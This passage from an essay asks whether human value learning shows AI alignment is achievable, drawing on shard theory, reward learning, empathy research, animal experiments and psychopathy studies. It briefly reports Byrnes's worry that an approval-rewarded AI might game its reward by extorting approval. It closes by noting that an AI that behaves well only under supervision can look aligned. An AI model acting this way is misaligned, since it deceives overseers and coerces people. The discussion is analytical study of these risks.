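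Millidge gives culture a larger role than shard theory or the recordings suggest. He thinks innate rewards are strong when people are hungry or in danger, but become sparse once those needs are met, as they are most of the time for people in rich countries. This leaves a lot of room for goals that people learn mostly through language. On his account, human values are mainly concepts learned from other people and are only loosely tied to innate drives. If so, the stability of adult values depends at least as much on the surrounding culture as on the brain's reward system.

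### Does reward become the goal?

Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a mind without becoming what the mind wants. In his example, a person eats pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the training does not strengthen a desire for reward.

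Turner's test for whether someone pursues reward is to separate reward from whatever usually comes with it. He defines a reward optimizer as someone who would reliably choose reward without the pizza over pizza without the reward. Training that selects for whatever earns the most reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as getting to the pizza, so it cannot by itself show that the learner came to want reward. Turner cites evolution and genetic fitness as an example.

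Turner accepts that people care about how things feel. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He expects intelligent learners to care about reward to some extent, as a secondary value.

De Font Reaulx points out in lecture slides from 2026 that theorists often want reward to play two conflicting roles. They want it to be simple enough to match the innate signals that update the brain, and also to be what a person is ultimately trying to achieve. Turner in effect gives up the second role.

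One objection is that Turner's argument was about a narrow class of learning methods, which strengthen whatever actions came before a reward and do no planning. People do plan, especially when a decision matters, and a planner that always picks the option with the highest predicted reward comes much closer to pursuing reward. Turner's defenders can reply that the planner aims at pizza and friends, which it values because of past learning. This reply works as long as learned values predict reward only roughly. The more accurately they predict it, the less pursuing what one values differs from pursuing reward.

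### Why the genome cannot point at "my family"

Turner argues that it is close to impossible for evolution to write many important values directly into the brain. A genome can specify a circuit that responds to simple features of a face, because signals from the eye arrive at a predictable place. It cannot easily specify a circuit that responds when someone thinks about their family. A child learns that concept after birth, probably in a cortex that starts out more or less random, and nobody could predict which neurons will encode it.

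Engineers face the same problem if they want to build an AI that values trees. Before training, the AI has no concept of a tree, so its makers cannot write a program that looks that concept up. Turner infers that the genome must work indirectly, through simple reward circuits and the general design of the learning system.

People who are blind from birth care about others, and Turner uses this to argue that such care doesn't come from a genetically specified circuit that locates the concept of a person by its position in the brain. That circuit could work if all brains developed their concepts in roughly the same places. But the functional areas of the brain are laid out very differently in people born blind, so a circuit set to the position where sighted people have the concept would miss it. If people came to care about each other through that circuit, people born blind should lack this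 care.

He has become much less certain of the conclusion. In 2022 he gave a 3% to 8% chance that the genome can reach several interesting mental events of this kind. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, after researchers developed a training method that steers chosen kinds of learning into chosen parts of an artificial network. Nobody knows whether the genome does anything similar.

### Drugs, levers and pleasure machines

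A more direct source of reward might displace values that were learned from reward. Wireheading means stimulating one's own reward circuits directly. James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. *Shard theory is it true for humans* recounts that the discovery began with an electrode that missed its target, and that the rats would press the lever to exhaustion, even while starving. Schultz and colleagues make the milder claim that rats often choose the stimulation over food and sex.

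Most people say they would refuse a machine that supplied pleasant experiences for the rest of their lives. Byrnes suggests this may be because they judge the offer by their present values. For example, someone who is desperate to prevent nuclear war and is halfway through a disarmament project will turn down a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, because the project would then fail.

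People also protect their values by avoiding experiences that might change them. Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted, and he calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. Because people can do this, a mathematical result that seems to threaten stable values does not apply to them. Under certain conditions, methods like the temporal-difference rule are guaranteed to learn the true value of every situation, which for a drug might be very high. But those conditions generally include trying everything often enough, and a person who never takes heroin never gets the reward that would teach them to value it. Turner concludes that parents should keep cocaine away from a child until the child can understand addiction.

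The rat at the lever has already felt the current, but the person who refuses the machine has not. The refusal therefore shows that people can see a threat to their values coming and avoid it, but not whether those values would survive the experience. People who have taken addictive drugs are better evidence about that. Some become addicted, and many of those who do wish they could stop.

The prediction-error account suggests why drugs are different from juice. Once the brain predicts the juice, the error shrinks to zero. Cocaine and amphetamine work partly by prolonging dopamine's effect on other neurons, so good prediction may not cancel the signal. Suppose a drug kept the error at 0.5 however well the user predicted it. With the learning rate used for the child, each dose would add 0.25 to the drug's value. Juice can never raise the value of holding a pouch above 1, but the drug would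 reach that level after four doses and keep climbing. Real addiction involves much more than this, including withdrawal and the user's circumstances. Addiction is still an awkward case for the optimist, because the harm comes through ordinary learning.

### Too much learning and too little

Byrnes argues more generally that the learning that adjusts desires never stops, and that it tends to make them fit the reward ever more closely, including any loopholes. The temporal-difference rule does not protect a value because its owner is glad to have it, as the empty juice pouch illustrates. Engineers call the exploitation of such loopholes specification gaming. Byrnes expects it to be a serious danger in an AI that learns the way brains do, since a system rewarded for human approval might get the most reward by extorting that approval.

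This matters for the existence proof because, if Byrnes is right, training by reward is not enough by itself to produce stable human values. Something also has to slow the training down or keep it away from certain values. People can do this through their behavior, for example by avoiding cigarettes, and Byrnes suggests that the brain also does it internally, by pausing some updates in some situations.

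Byrnes's simplest case is a fear of spiders. An innate alarm reaction trains part of the brain to predict when alarm is coming. But a strong enough prediction can set off the alarm by itself, and the brain then treats the alarm as confirmation. Because the brain doesn't learn from harmless spiders that they are harmless, the fear can last through thousands of encounters unless the person has carefully designed therapy. A similar mechanism might protect desirable traits too. Byrnes believes compassion depends on one, in which the brain learns about people only when they are present and keeps applying what it learned when they are absent.

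Byrnes thinks the obvious remedy for an AI, to stop adjusting its desires once they look good, leads to the opposite danger. The first problem is path dependence, since the desires that became permanent would depend on which ones happened to form early, and this might come down to accidents of training. Byrnes illustrates the risk of fixing values too soon with radical teenagers who tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative. Most people are later glad that their values kept changing, though he concedes that this may be partly rationalisation.

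Byrnes thinks the second problem, concept extrapolation, is the major one. Concepts that people value, such as honesty and human flourishing, are loose bundles of associations, and new knowledge or technology can separate those associations. He gives the example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to abandon the faith, which fits some ideas of helping a person and conflicts with others. Someone facing such a case considers it from several angles, consulting their innate social reactions each time, until they arrive at a feeling about it. A mind with fixed desires and no such reactions would have nothing to consult, so it might settle the matter more or less at random or stop caring about the concept altogether.

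If a brain learns too much from reward, loopholes in the reward can distort its values, but if it learns too little, its values can't adapt when the world changes. Byrnes calls this choice "pick your poison" and offers no general solution. People seem to manage with a mixture of desires, some that change easily and others that hardly change at all, but nobody has worked out in detail what in the brain determines which are which.

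A reader who replied to Byrnes thinks he gives too much credit to innate reactions. The reader argues that much of morality comes from culture and deliberate reasoning, and only later reaches the emotions. The reader's example is utilitarianism, the doctrine that everyone's welfare counts equally. Very few people before the eighteenth century had intuitions that matched it, yet some people who have lived with the idea for long enough now feel its demands viscerally. If this is right, a person can first accept a principle because of an argument and later come to want what it recommends.

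## Is care for others learned or built into the reward system?

Shard theory's account of friendship assumes that children already find smiles rewarding. A child whose brain did not reward smiles would learn something different from the same friends. What the human example shows about alignment, and how much engineers would have to build in by hand, therefore depends on where that early reward comes from.

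### Byrnes's hypothesis

Byrnes thinks evolution supplied the early social rewards. He accepts that a genome cannot simply locate a learned concept such as "my family", and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) is his attempt to solve this problem. The innate steering circuits, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, can respond to the shape of a face or the sound of a voice. They cannot understand the news that a classmate finds you attractive, yet the news feels good at once, so something has to translate between learned concepts and innate rewards.

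The translation he proposes takes a fraction of a second. Suppose Maya notices that her colleague Zoe looks tense.

1. Innate detectors respond to Zoe's face, voice or way of walking, and turn on a signal that means roughly "this is about another person".
2. That signal briefly draws Maya's attention away from the sensations of her own body. The part of her cortex that represents feelings then settles on whatever fits the rest of her thought, which is about Zoe, so it represents tension.
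3. A predictor elsewhere in Maya's brain has learned from her own past which of these patterns go with her own distress. It responds to the pattern as usual.
4. The innate circuits receive the prediction of distress and the signal about another person together. The combination means that someone else is distressed, and the circuits can issue a reward or a punishment accordingly.

The predictor in step 3 learns only while Maya attends to her own body, so her own calm doesn't correct its predictions about Zoe. Another learned predictor triggers the signal in step 1 when Maya is merely thinking about Zoe, so the process can work when Zoe is absent.

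Byrnes adds a setting that runs from friend to enemy. If Maya's brain has marked Zoe as a friend, Zoe's pleasure is rewarding to her and Zoe's distress is unpleasant. If it has marked Zoe as an enemy, these reactions reverse and Maya feels spite. Arousal, a brief rise in alertness, scales the response to how much seems to be at stake, so a boss's mood affects Maya more than a friendly neighbour's.

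Byrnes is very confident that the brain has separate learning and steering circuits, innate detectors for other people, and predictors that extend those detectors. He feels "pretty good" about the idea that we briefly read other people's feelings. His proposed circuit for turning this reading into compassion or spite is newer and more speculative, and he calls it oversimplified at best. He knows of nobody who has found the neurons behind the friend-or-enemy setting. To look for the signal in step 1, he suggests finding an innate face detector, tracing the cells it connects to, and studying them one by one.

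### Sympathy, approval and pride

*Social drives 1* divides the output of this circuit into four kinds of reward, according to whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: their liking feels good and their disapproval feels bad |
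| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with them feels good |

Sympathy Reward would produce compassion in the most direct way, because relieving a friend's suffering removes something unpleasant for the helper. For compassion to last, though, the reward must also arrive when the friend is out of sight. Byrnes argues that thoughts can trigger real reward or punishment signals, so thinking of a sick friend in another city hurts, just as a spider stays alarming after you close your eyes. Byrnes also argues that Sympathy Reward influences moral reasoning, since people accept principles such as preventing all suffering partly because they feel right.

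The same reward gives people a reason not to notice suffering. They can look away, decide that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. Byrnes finds it puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. He attributes this partly to Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine being admired for compassion.

The same circuit also produces Approval Reward. It fires strongly when Zoe looks Maya in the eye or says hello, and at those moments Zoe is thinking about Maya. Maya therefore learns to want Zoe's good opinion as well as Zoe's happiness. Byrnes uses this to explain norm-following, the desire to live in a way that one's friends and idols would approve of. People take their norms from those they admire. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. People can therefore learn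 to value honesty or ruthlessness, depending on whom they admire.

This would also explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching. Imagining an admirer's reaction gives a faint version of the reward, a feeling Byrnes calls pride, and he suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day without noticing. A person who could cheat in perfect secrecy still feels a twinge, much as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside stays nervous. He thinks the effect may be very small in any one case, and he gives reasons to expect that people will often break a norm when they are sure they will get away with it.

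One reader pointed out that Approval Reward can explain why people punish those who break norms once punishment is common, because punishing a liar shows others that you value honesty. But it can't explain how punishment began, when nobody would yet have read it that way. Byrnes replied that anger at people who get in one's way comes first, for reasons unrelated to approval. Others then learn to read anger as a sign of what someone values, and showing it becomes a way to win approval.

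The hypothesis of a circuit that can produce compassion, indifference, spite, obedience or rebellion is consistent with almost anything people do, so everyday behaviour is a weak test of that hypothesis. Better tests compare it with rival explanations that make different predictions, or use experiments that change one factor at a time.

### Could empathy come free with learning?

Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that evolution did not have to add empathy as a special ability. A brain can't experience every possible situation, so it estimates the reward in new situations from their resemblance to old ones. It probably uses much the same concept of pain for itself and for others, because storing two copies of every concept would take about twice the space and twice the experience. So a reward predictor that has learned that one's own pain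 is bad will also respond, to some extent, to another's pain. Strictly speaking this response is an error, but it makes others' feelings matter to a selfish learner.

If Millidge is right, empathy should be strongest towards those who most resemble the learner, and nearly all mammals should show some. He cites evidence for both. People empathise more with members of their own group and with species more closely related to humans, and rats will forgo food if the lever that delivers it also shocks another rat. He allows that evolution then shaped this response, often by suppressing it. He points to a brain-imaging study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents in which both groups first responded to the pain of either side, then suppressed their response to the other side's.

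Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that a brain would quickly correct the error. Suppose a baby who loves hugs also brightens when someone else gets one. The baby gets no hug, so the prediction fails. With the learning rate of 0.5 used earlier for the juice pouch, the value of watching someone else's hug would fall from 1 to 0.5 after one sighting and to about 0.03 after five. Tofu and feta look alike, but adults who like tofu do not keep liking feta for that reason once they have tasted it. Seeing Ahmed eat tofu is at least as different from eating it yourself, since only eating it fills you up. Byrnes concludes that something must stop the correction, and in his own account the pause in learning does this.

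Millidge partly concedes the point. He thinks people do lose a good deal of empathy with age and experience, as the correction predicts, and that repeated exposure hardens them to strong scenes. Where empathy survives, he suggests that the brain responds to the mistaken signal with a real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend. This is close to Byrnes's circuit, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of the circuit the genome has to specify.

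Russell Church reported in 1959 that rats trained to press a lever for food slowed down or stopped when each press shocked a rat they could see. Millidge relies on this kind of result, but the reluctance wore off quickly. It may have faded because the brain soon unlearned a spillover, or because the rats got used to the noise.

Alternatively, the correction may never come because other people's happiness really does predict one's own reward. A commenter on Byrnes's essay made this argument about young animals that depend on others for food. Byrnes doubted that such learning would last, since people drop many childhood habits, such as bedtimes and religious practices, once their circumstances change.

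*Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, run by psychologists led by Yi Zhang at the University of Southern California. Participants watched a cartoon character in happy and unhappy moments, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle, and gained or lost money after each scene. Some gained money when the character was happy, and others when it was unhappy. Those who gained when it was happy later reported more empathy for it in new scenes. The effect continued when scenes no longer brought rewards, according to Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care*, the university's account of the work. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character. Those who had gained from its happiness were more likely to pick a card it would like, or hesitated longer before picking another,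 even when choosing its favourite meant losing points.

So ordinary reward learning can attach value to another's feelings, and the value carries over to situations the learner has not met. The experiments are much weaker evidence about where care comes from. The participants were adults who already knew how to care about someone, and the training may have directed that capacity towards a new character. The effect also lasted through a session on a computer, which is a weak test of whether it would survive years without reward. The comparison group lost money when the character was happy, so some of the difference may be resentment in that group.

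### What culture can supply

Many researchers think people learn morality mainly from others. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether empathy spreads by example. After women in the studies watched someone respond with or without empathy, their own empathy ratings moved in the same direction. The effect was stronger when the example came from a person than from a computer. Watching the examples also changed activity in the anterior insula, a region that responds to one's own pain and to other people's.

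Norms can spread through approval as well as example. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval has worked as a reward and disapproval as a punishment since early in human history, so people pass on patterns of behaviour by praising and scolding one another. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes mental mechanisms, which many researchers now accept in some form, that lead people to learn local rules, follow them and punish those who break them. Much of this happens quickly and without deliberation.

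Both kinds of transmission still need a starting reward. Praise can teach only a learner who likes praise. A child might come to like it by the juice-pouch route, because smiles and kind words so often come just before food and comfort. Byrnes thinks the liking is innate. He argues that if wanting admiration were just a sensible habit that everyone learns, people from the same culture would all have it to about the same degree, and they don't. Concern for status also appears in every culture he knows of, though what earns status varies enormously. This suggests that culture supplies most of the content of morality, while the motive to absorb it comes from something more basic. However, a taste for approval that every infant learned in the first months of life would produce much the same general patterns.

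### Circuits for care in animals

Experimenters can change an animal's brain and see whether its care for others changes too. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has done this with mice. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but males start caring for pups around the time their own young are due. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Dulac and colleagues (2014) identified a group of cells in the hypothalamus that are active when mice of either sex look after pups. When the researchers destroyed these cells, parental care broke down in both sexes. When they activated the cells with light in virgin males, the males groomed pups instead of attacking them.

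Kohl, Dulac and colleagues found in 2018 that separate sets of these cells handle different parts of parenting. Some connect to a midbrain area that controls grooming. Others connect to the region that contains the dopamine neurons, and stimulating this second set made mice more willing to climb a barrier to reach pups. An innate circuit for care feeds directly into the system that drives reward learning, as Byrnes's account requires. He had guessed that the signal about another person might be in the same part of the hypothalamus. Stimulating the cells with light can produce caring behaviour such as grooming, but the experiment doesn't show that the mouse wants the pups' welfare for the pups' sake.

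Prairie voles and meadow voles are close relatives with much the same capacity to learn, but prairie voles form lasting pairs and raise their young together, while meadow voles generally do not. Prairie voles also have many more receptors for the hormone vasopressin in the ventral pallidum, a part of the forebrain involved in reward. Lim, Young and colleagues (2004) used a virus to add the receptor gene to that area in male meadow voles. After a day with a female, the treated males preferred to huddle with her over a stranger, while untreated males did not.

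This is strong evidence that the wiring of the reward system helps determine what an animal becomes attached to. The idea that one receptor explains one kind of bond has held up less well. Prairie voles also have an unusual distribution of receptors for oxytocin, a related hormone, and drugs that block these receptors prevent pair-bonding. But Berendzen, Manoli and colleagues (2023) bred prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptors, and the animals still formed pairs and raised pups. Presumably other mechanisms compensate during development, so an engineer could not reproduce the vole's bonding by copying a single receptor.

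The best-known case of adults helping each other comes from rats. Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, housed rats in pairs for two weeks, then shut one rat of each pair in a narrow tube that the other could open from outside. Over twelve daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to free their cagemate and kept doing so. Only 5 of 40 control rats, which faced things such as an empty tube or a toy rat, regularly opened the door. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the free rats usually opened both tubes and left some of the chocolate for the other rat. Some rats also kept opening the door when it released the cagemate into a separate arena.

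Critics doubt that rats free trapped cagemates out of empathy. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2012) pointed out that an animal can do something helpful without wanting to help. Silberberg and colleagues (2014) found that rats were slow to open the door when their first releases put the other rat out of reach, but quick once opening had led to contact, which suggests that they wanted company. Byrnes himself does not think results like these require his circuit, since a rat in a good mood may squeak in a way that other rats find rewarding. However, in a later study by Bartal's group, rats given an anti-anxiety drug stopped freeing their cagemates but still opened the tube for chocolate, so the free rat's own distress seems to be part of its motivation.

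Bartal and colleagues (2014) ran the most useful rat experiment for separating nature from nurture. Rats freed strangers of their own strain but ignored strangers of a strain they had never lived with. After two weeks of living with one rat of the other strain, they helped strangers of that strain too. The researchers then had mothers of another strain raise rat pups from birth. As adults, these rats helped strangers of the foster strain but not strangers of their own biological strain. Rats seem to have a motive to help, with experience determining whom they help, and they had to learn even which animals counted as their own kind. A friend-or-enemy setting with a learned input would produce roughly this behavior.

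### Why some people don't care

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion and a lack of guilt or concern for others. The small minority of people who have it learn to speak, plan and read others' intentions without learning to care much about them. Byrnes suspects that the root cause is low arousal. On his account, arousal multiplies the compassion circuit's output, so both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward would be weak, while hunger and other drives would work normally. He attributes some psychopaths' appetite for dominance to a separate drive to be feared. Millidge argues that psychopaths differ in more than empathy. They also tend to have blunted emotions, poor self-control and trouble learning from punishment, and he takes this to mean that their reward prediction is faulty in general.

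Twin studies can show whether genes matter, but not whether care is learned or built into the reward system. In *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds*, Viding, Blair and colleagues (2005) used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of British twins to identify children in roughly the top tenth for callous-unemotional traits, a childhood pattern of little guilt or empathy that sometimes precedes adult psychopathy. They then measured how extreme the other twin was. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so doubling the difference in how closely the two kinds of co-twin resemble the selected children gives a rough estimate of genetic influence. For example, if identical co-twins were on average 70% as far above the mean as the selected children, and fraternal co-twins 40%, the estimate would be 2 × (0.70 − 0.40),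 or 60%.

The twin study estimated the heritability of callous traits at 67% and found no detectable effect of the home the twins shared. Among children with serious behaviour problems, genes accounted for about 81% of the problem behaviour in those who also had callous traits, and about 30% in those who did not. The same teacher often rated both twins, which can distort such figures. But the difference between the two groups is large, and it is hard to explain if children simply learn callousness from harsh homes.

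Genes could reduce care by weakening a social reward, as Byrnes thinks, or by impairing learning from reward in general, as Millidge thinks. Heritability also describes differences within one population, and few of the twins' parents would have been extremely neglectful. Genetic risk doesn't settle a child's character either. In a 2016 study, Hyde and colleagues followed 561 adopted children. Antisocial behaviour in the birth mothers, who had little or no contact with the children, predicted early callous behaviour, but the link was weaker when adoptive mothers gave plenty of praise and encouragement.

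### Children without a caregiver

Twin studies provide little evidence about what happens when children lack an ordinary upbringing. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, Charles Nelson, Charles Zeanah and Nathan Fox studied this in 136 children, aged six months to two and a half years, who lived in Romanian orphanages where one member of staff might look after a dozen children. Starting in 2001, the team randomly assigned half of them to foster families that it recruited and supported, while the other half stayed in the usual care. Random assignment avoided the bias that could have arisen if families had chosen the healthiest children.

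At three and a half, 49% of the foster children were securely attached to their caregiver, meaning that they sought comfort from that person and could be soothed, compared with about 18% of children who stayed in institutional care and 65% of local children who had always lived with their families. Earlier placement generally gave better results, and the rough dividing line for attachment was age two.

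Humphreys and colleagues (2015) measured callous-unemotional traits in the same children at about age twelve. Those who had lived in institutions scored higher than those who never had. Foster care lowered boys' scores but had no clear effect on girls' scores. The boys' improvement seemed to come mainly from caregivers who responded to their distress, while general warmth explained less of it. The finding in boys comes from a few dozen children, and dividing a small sample by sex makes chance results more likely. However, many of the children assigned to institutions later moved to families too, which would make the benefit of foster care look smaller than it was.

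Deprivation made callousness more likely, but not all the children who stayed in institutions became callous. Nearly one in five formed a secure attachment, even though they received very little care on average. Either some staff gave particular children more care than the average suggests, or children have an innate readiness to attach that needs little care to develop.

### What reward, learning and upbringing contribute

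The evidence for a specific innate contribution is strongest in animals. A patch of the hypothalamus can switch a mouse from killing pups to grooming them, and a change in one receptor can alter what a vole becomes attached to. Nobody has done equivalent experiments in people, so the inference from mouse parenting to human compassion rests on similar brain regions and on the twin studies. General learning from reward alone looks unlikely to be enough, because Byrnes's objection about correction is a good one and Millidge's answer to it adds extra mechanisms. The circuit Byrnes proposes is still a guess about what those mechanisms are.

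Learning appears to determine who receives care and what that care involves. The fostered rats had to learn which strain to help, and a few minutes of paired rewards changed how people felt about a cartoon. Learned care is therefore easy to extend, but people can also learn to withhold it. Upbringing seems to act earlier by giving the child a person whose responses are worth predicting. The twin results suggest that good parenting beyond some ordinary level may make little difference to callousness. The near absence of a caregiver, however, makes a large difference.

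The alignment proof is therefore best read as a proof about learning with a particular kind of reward system and childhood. This weakens its support for the hope that care will emerge from general intelligence and a large amount of human experience, since some people have both and do not care much about others. It is less discouraging for the project Turner and Pope proposed. If Byrnes is even roughly right, the innate part is small enough to describe in a few steps, and an engineer could leave out the setting that turns sympathy into spite. Byrnes has considered this, but he worries that a mind without spite would misread it in others, because the circuit he proposes recognises other people's feelings by comparing them with its owner's.

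## How reliably do people grow up to care about others?

According to the alignment proof, most people come to care about others, but "most" could mean 51% or 99%. Nobody has measured the share directly. The best evidence is whether toddlers help strangers, whether adults help when it requires a sacrifice, and how many adults seem to lack concern for others altogether.

### Toddlers and infants

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), Warneken and Tomasello watched 24 children aged 18 months while a man they had just met ran into small difficulties, such as dropping a marker and being unable to reach it, or bumping into a closed cabinet with his hands full of magazines. Each task had a similar control version in which the man had no problem. For example, he threw the marker down on purpose. Each child saw five tasks with a problem and five without.

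In six of the ten tasks, the children did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man needed it. They took about five seconds on average, and 84% of the helping came before he had looked at them or said anything. He never rewarded or praised them. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once. This is weak evidence of near-universal kindness, because that count would include a child who helped once and ignored the man four times, and picking up a marker takes very little effort.

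In a later study, *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello gave some children a material reward for helping. Those children then helped less than children who had received praise or nothing. If toddlers helped only because rewards had strengthened the habit, more reward should have made them help more. The result suggests that the children already wanted to help and that the material reward weakened this motivation.

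The evidence from younger infants is much weaker than it once looked. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that struggled to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either character, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the study with detailed advice from Hamlin in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance.

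The ManyBabies consortium then ran the hill experiment in 37 laboratories. About half of the several hundred infants in the analysis chose the helper. The consortium's paper, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, appears later, or does not exist. Other methods may still detect a preference. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found one using a scene with a ball and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. An infant can like a helpful character without caring about anyone, so the toddlers are better evidence for the existence proof than the infants.

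### Lost wallets

In the widest test of adults, *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. They gave each wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office, said they had found it in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held $13.45 in local currency, adjusted for prices. The researchers then recorded whether anyone emailed the owner within 100 days.

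Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money, and the rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the team also tried $94.15, the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Only 18% of a sample of the public and 29% of a sample of academic economists correctly predicted that the American rate would rise with the sum. On average, the public sample guessed 73% for a wallet without money and 55% for one with $94.15.

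Only part of this honesty looks like care. In the same three countries, employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet containing money and a key than one containing money alone. This gap is the clearest sign of concern for the owner, because the key matters only to the owner. Cohn and colleagues explain the effect of money mainly by people's dislike of seeing themselves as thieves, a motive closer to what Byrnes calls pride than to sympathy. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing when it held more money, but a key made no reliable difference to that feeling. For 60% of the wallets without money, employees never emailed the owner, even though the owner's address and key were in plain view.

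Reporting rates also ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, and differences in wealth explain little of this. Some of the range may reflect how people prefer to communicate. In *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and also went back for the wallets. Employees sent about as many emails as in the original experiment, but they had kept most of the wallets safe, and the researchers recovered about 78%. Chinese participants in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty* (2025) were much more likely to list WeChat, a messaging app, than email as the contact on their own belongings. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, a record of attempts to replicate the experiment, lists the outcome as mixed.

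Yang and colleagues also reported that employees in more collectivist parts of China kept wallets safe more often. The original team replied in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"* that this result came from a statistical error. The analysis included both each city's collectivism score and a separate variable for each city, which counted the same information twice. When they removed the duplication, the effect disappeared. They also found that 88% of the employees who emailed returned everything in the wallet, against 64% of those who kept it safe without emailing. So the original figure for China was probably too low, but safekeeping is not quite the same as honesty. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues (2022) add that a country's reporting rate helps predict its economic development and government effectiveness, even after allowing for older measures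 of trust and honesty. That would be surprising if the rates reflected only email habits.

### Paying to spare a stranger pain

A more direct way to test care is to measure what people will give up to keep someone else from suffering. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) had people choose between options that paired different amounts of money for themselves with different numbers of painful electric shocks, which went either to them or to an anonymous stranger. The researchers report that most people gave up more money to reduce the stranger's pain than to reduce their own.

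Psychologists call this hyperaltruism, and later studies have found it again, but the finding is narrower than the name suggests. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes an online version with imaginary shocks, in which participants chose fewer shocks and less money in 46% of trials when the shocks were for a stranger and 37% when they were for themselves. They cared more about the stranger's pain than their own, but still took the money in most trials. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, Welborn and colleagues, 2017) confirmed the original result and also let people accept shocks themselves to earn money for the stranger. Some did, but over the whole experiment participants ended up with more money and less pain than the stranger.

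What people say they would do is a poor guide to how much they care about others. *What we say and what we do* compares imaginary and real choices between keeping money and sparing another person painful shocks. As the researchers predicted, participants were more willing to cause harm when the choice was real. They gave up most of the money to protect the other person in the imaginary version, but kept most of it in the real one.

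### How many people lack concern?

Psychopathy rates are the closest thing to a measure of how often people grow up not caring about others. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 people. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%.

| Group | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
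|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Samples tested with the PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Samples tested in other ways | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

The PCL-R is a 20-item checklist that a trained assessor scores from an interview and the person's records. Researchers usually count a score of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy. Other tests, mostly self-report questionnaires, give a rate more than four times as high. The choice of test may not fully explain the difference, because studies that used different tests also recruited different kinds of people. When Sanz-García and colleagues analyzed the test and the kind of sample together, the effect of the test just missed statistical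 significance and the effect of the sample remained.

Neither kind of test measures care alone. Researchers developed the PCL-R with prisoners, and some of its items concern criminal history, so it could miss a callous person who obeys the law. Most evidence also suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, in which case the rate depends on the cutoff researchers choose. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) reports rates for the same 682 people under six definitions, and the rates differed but were all low. A reasonable estimate is that one to five adults in a hundred have little concern for others, partly for genetic reasons. The many people just below the cutoff may not care much either.

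### Do children acquire the values their parents intend?

A developer wants a system to acquire particular values, which is harder to achieve than getting it to care about something. Parents face a similar problem, because they can carry out their intentions only indirectly and their children learn from many other people.

In studies by the psychologist Grazyna Kochanska, mothers forbade their toddlers to touch a shelf of attractive toys. Some children accepted the rule willingly, while others obeyed only as long as their mother kept reminding them. When the mother left the room, the willing children were more likely to leave the toys alone. Similarly, an AI system that behaves well only under supervision can look the same as one that has accepted the rule.

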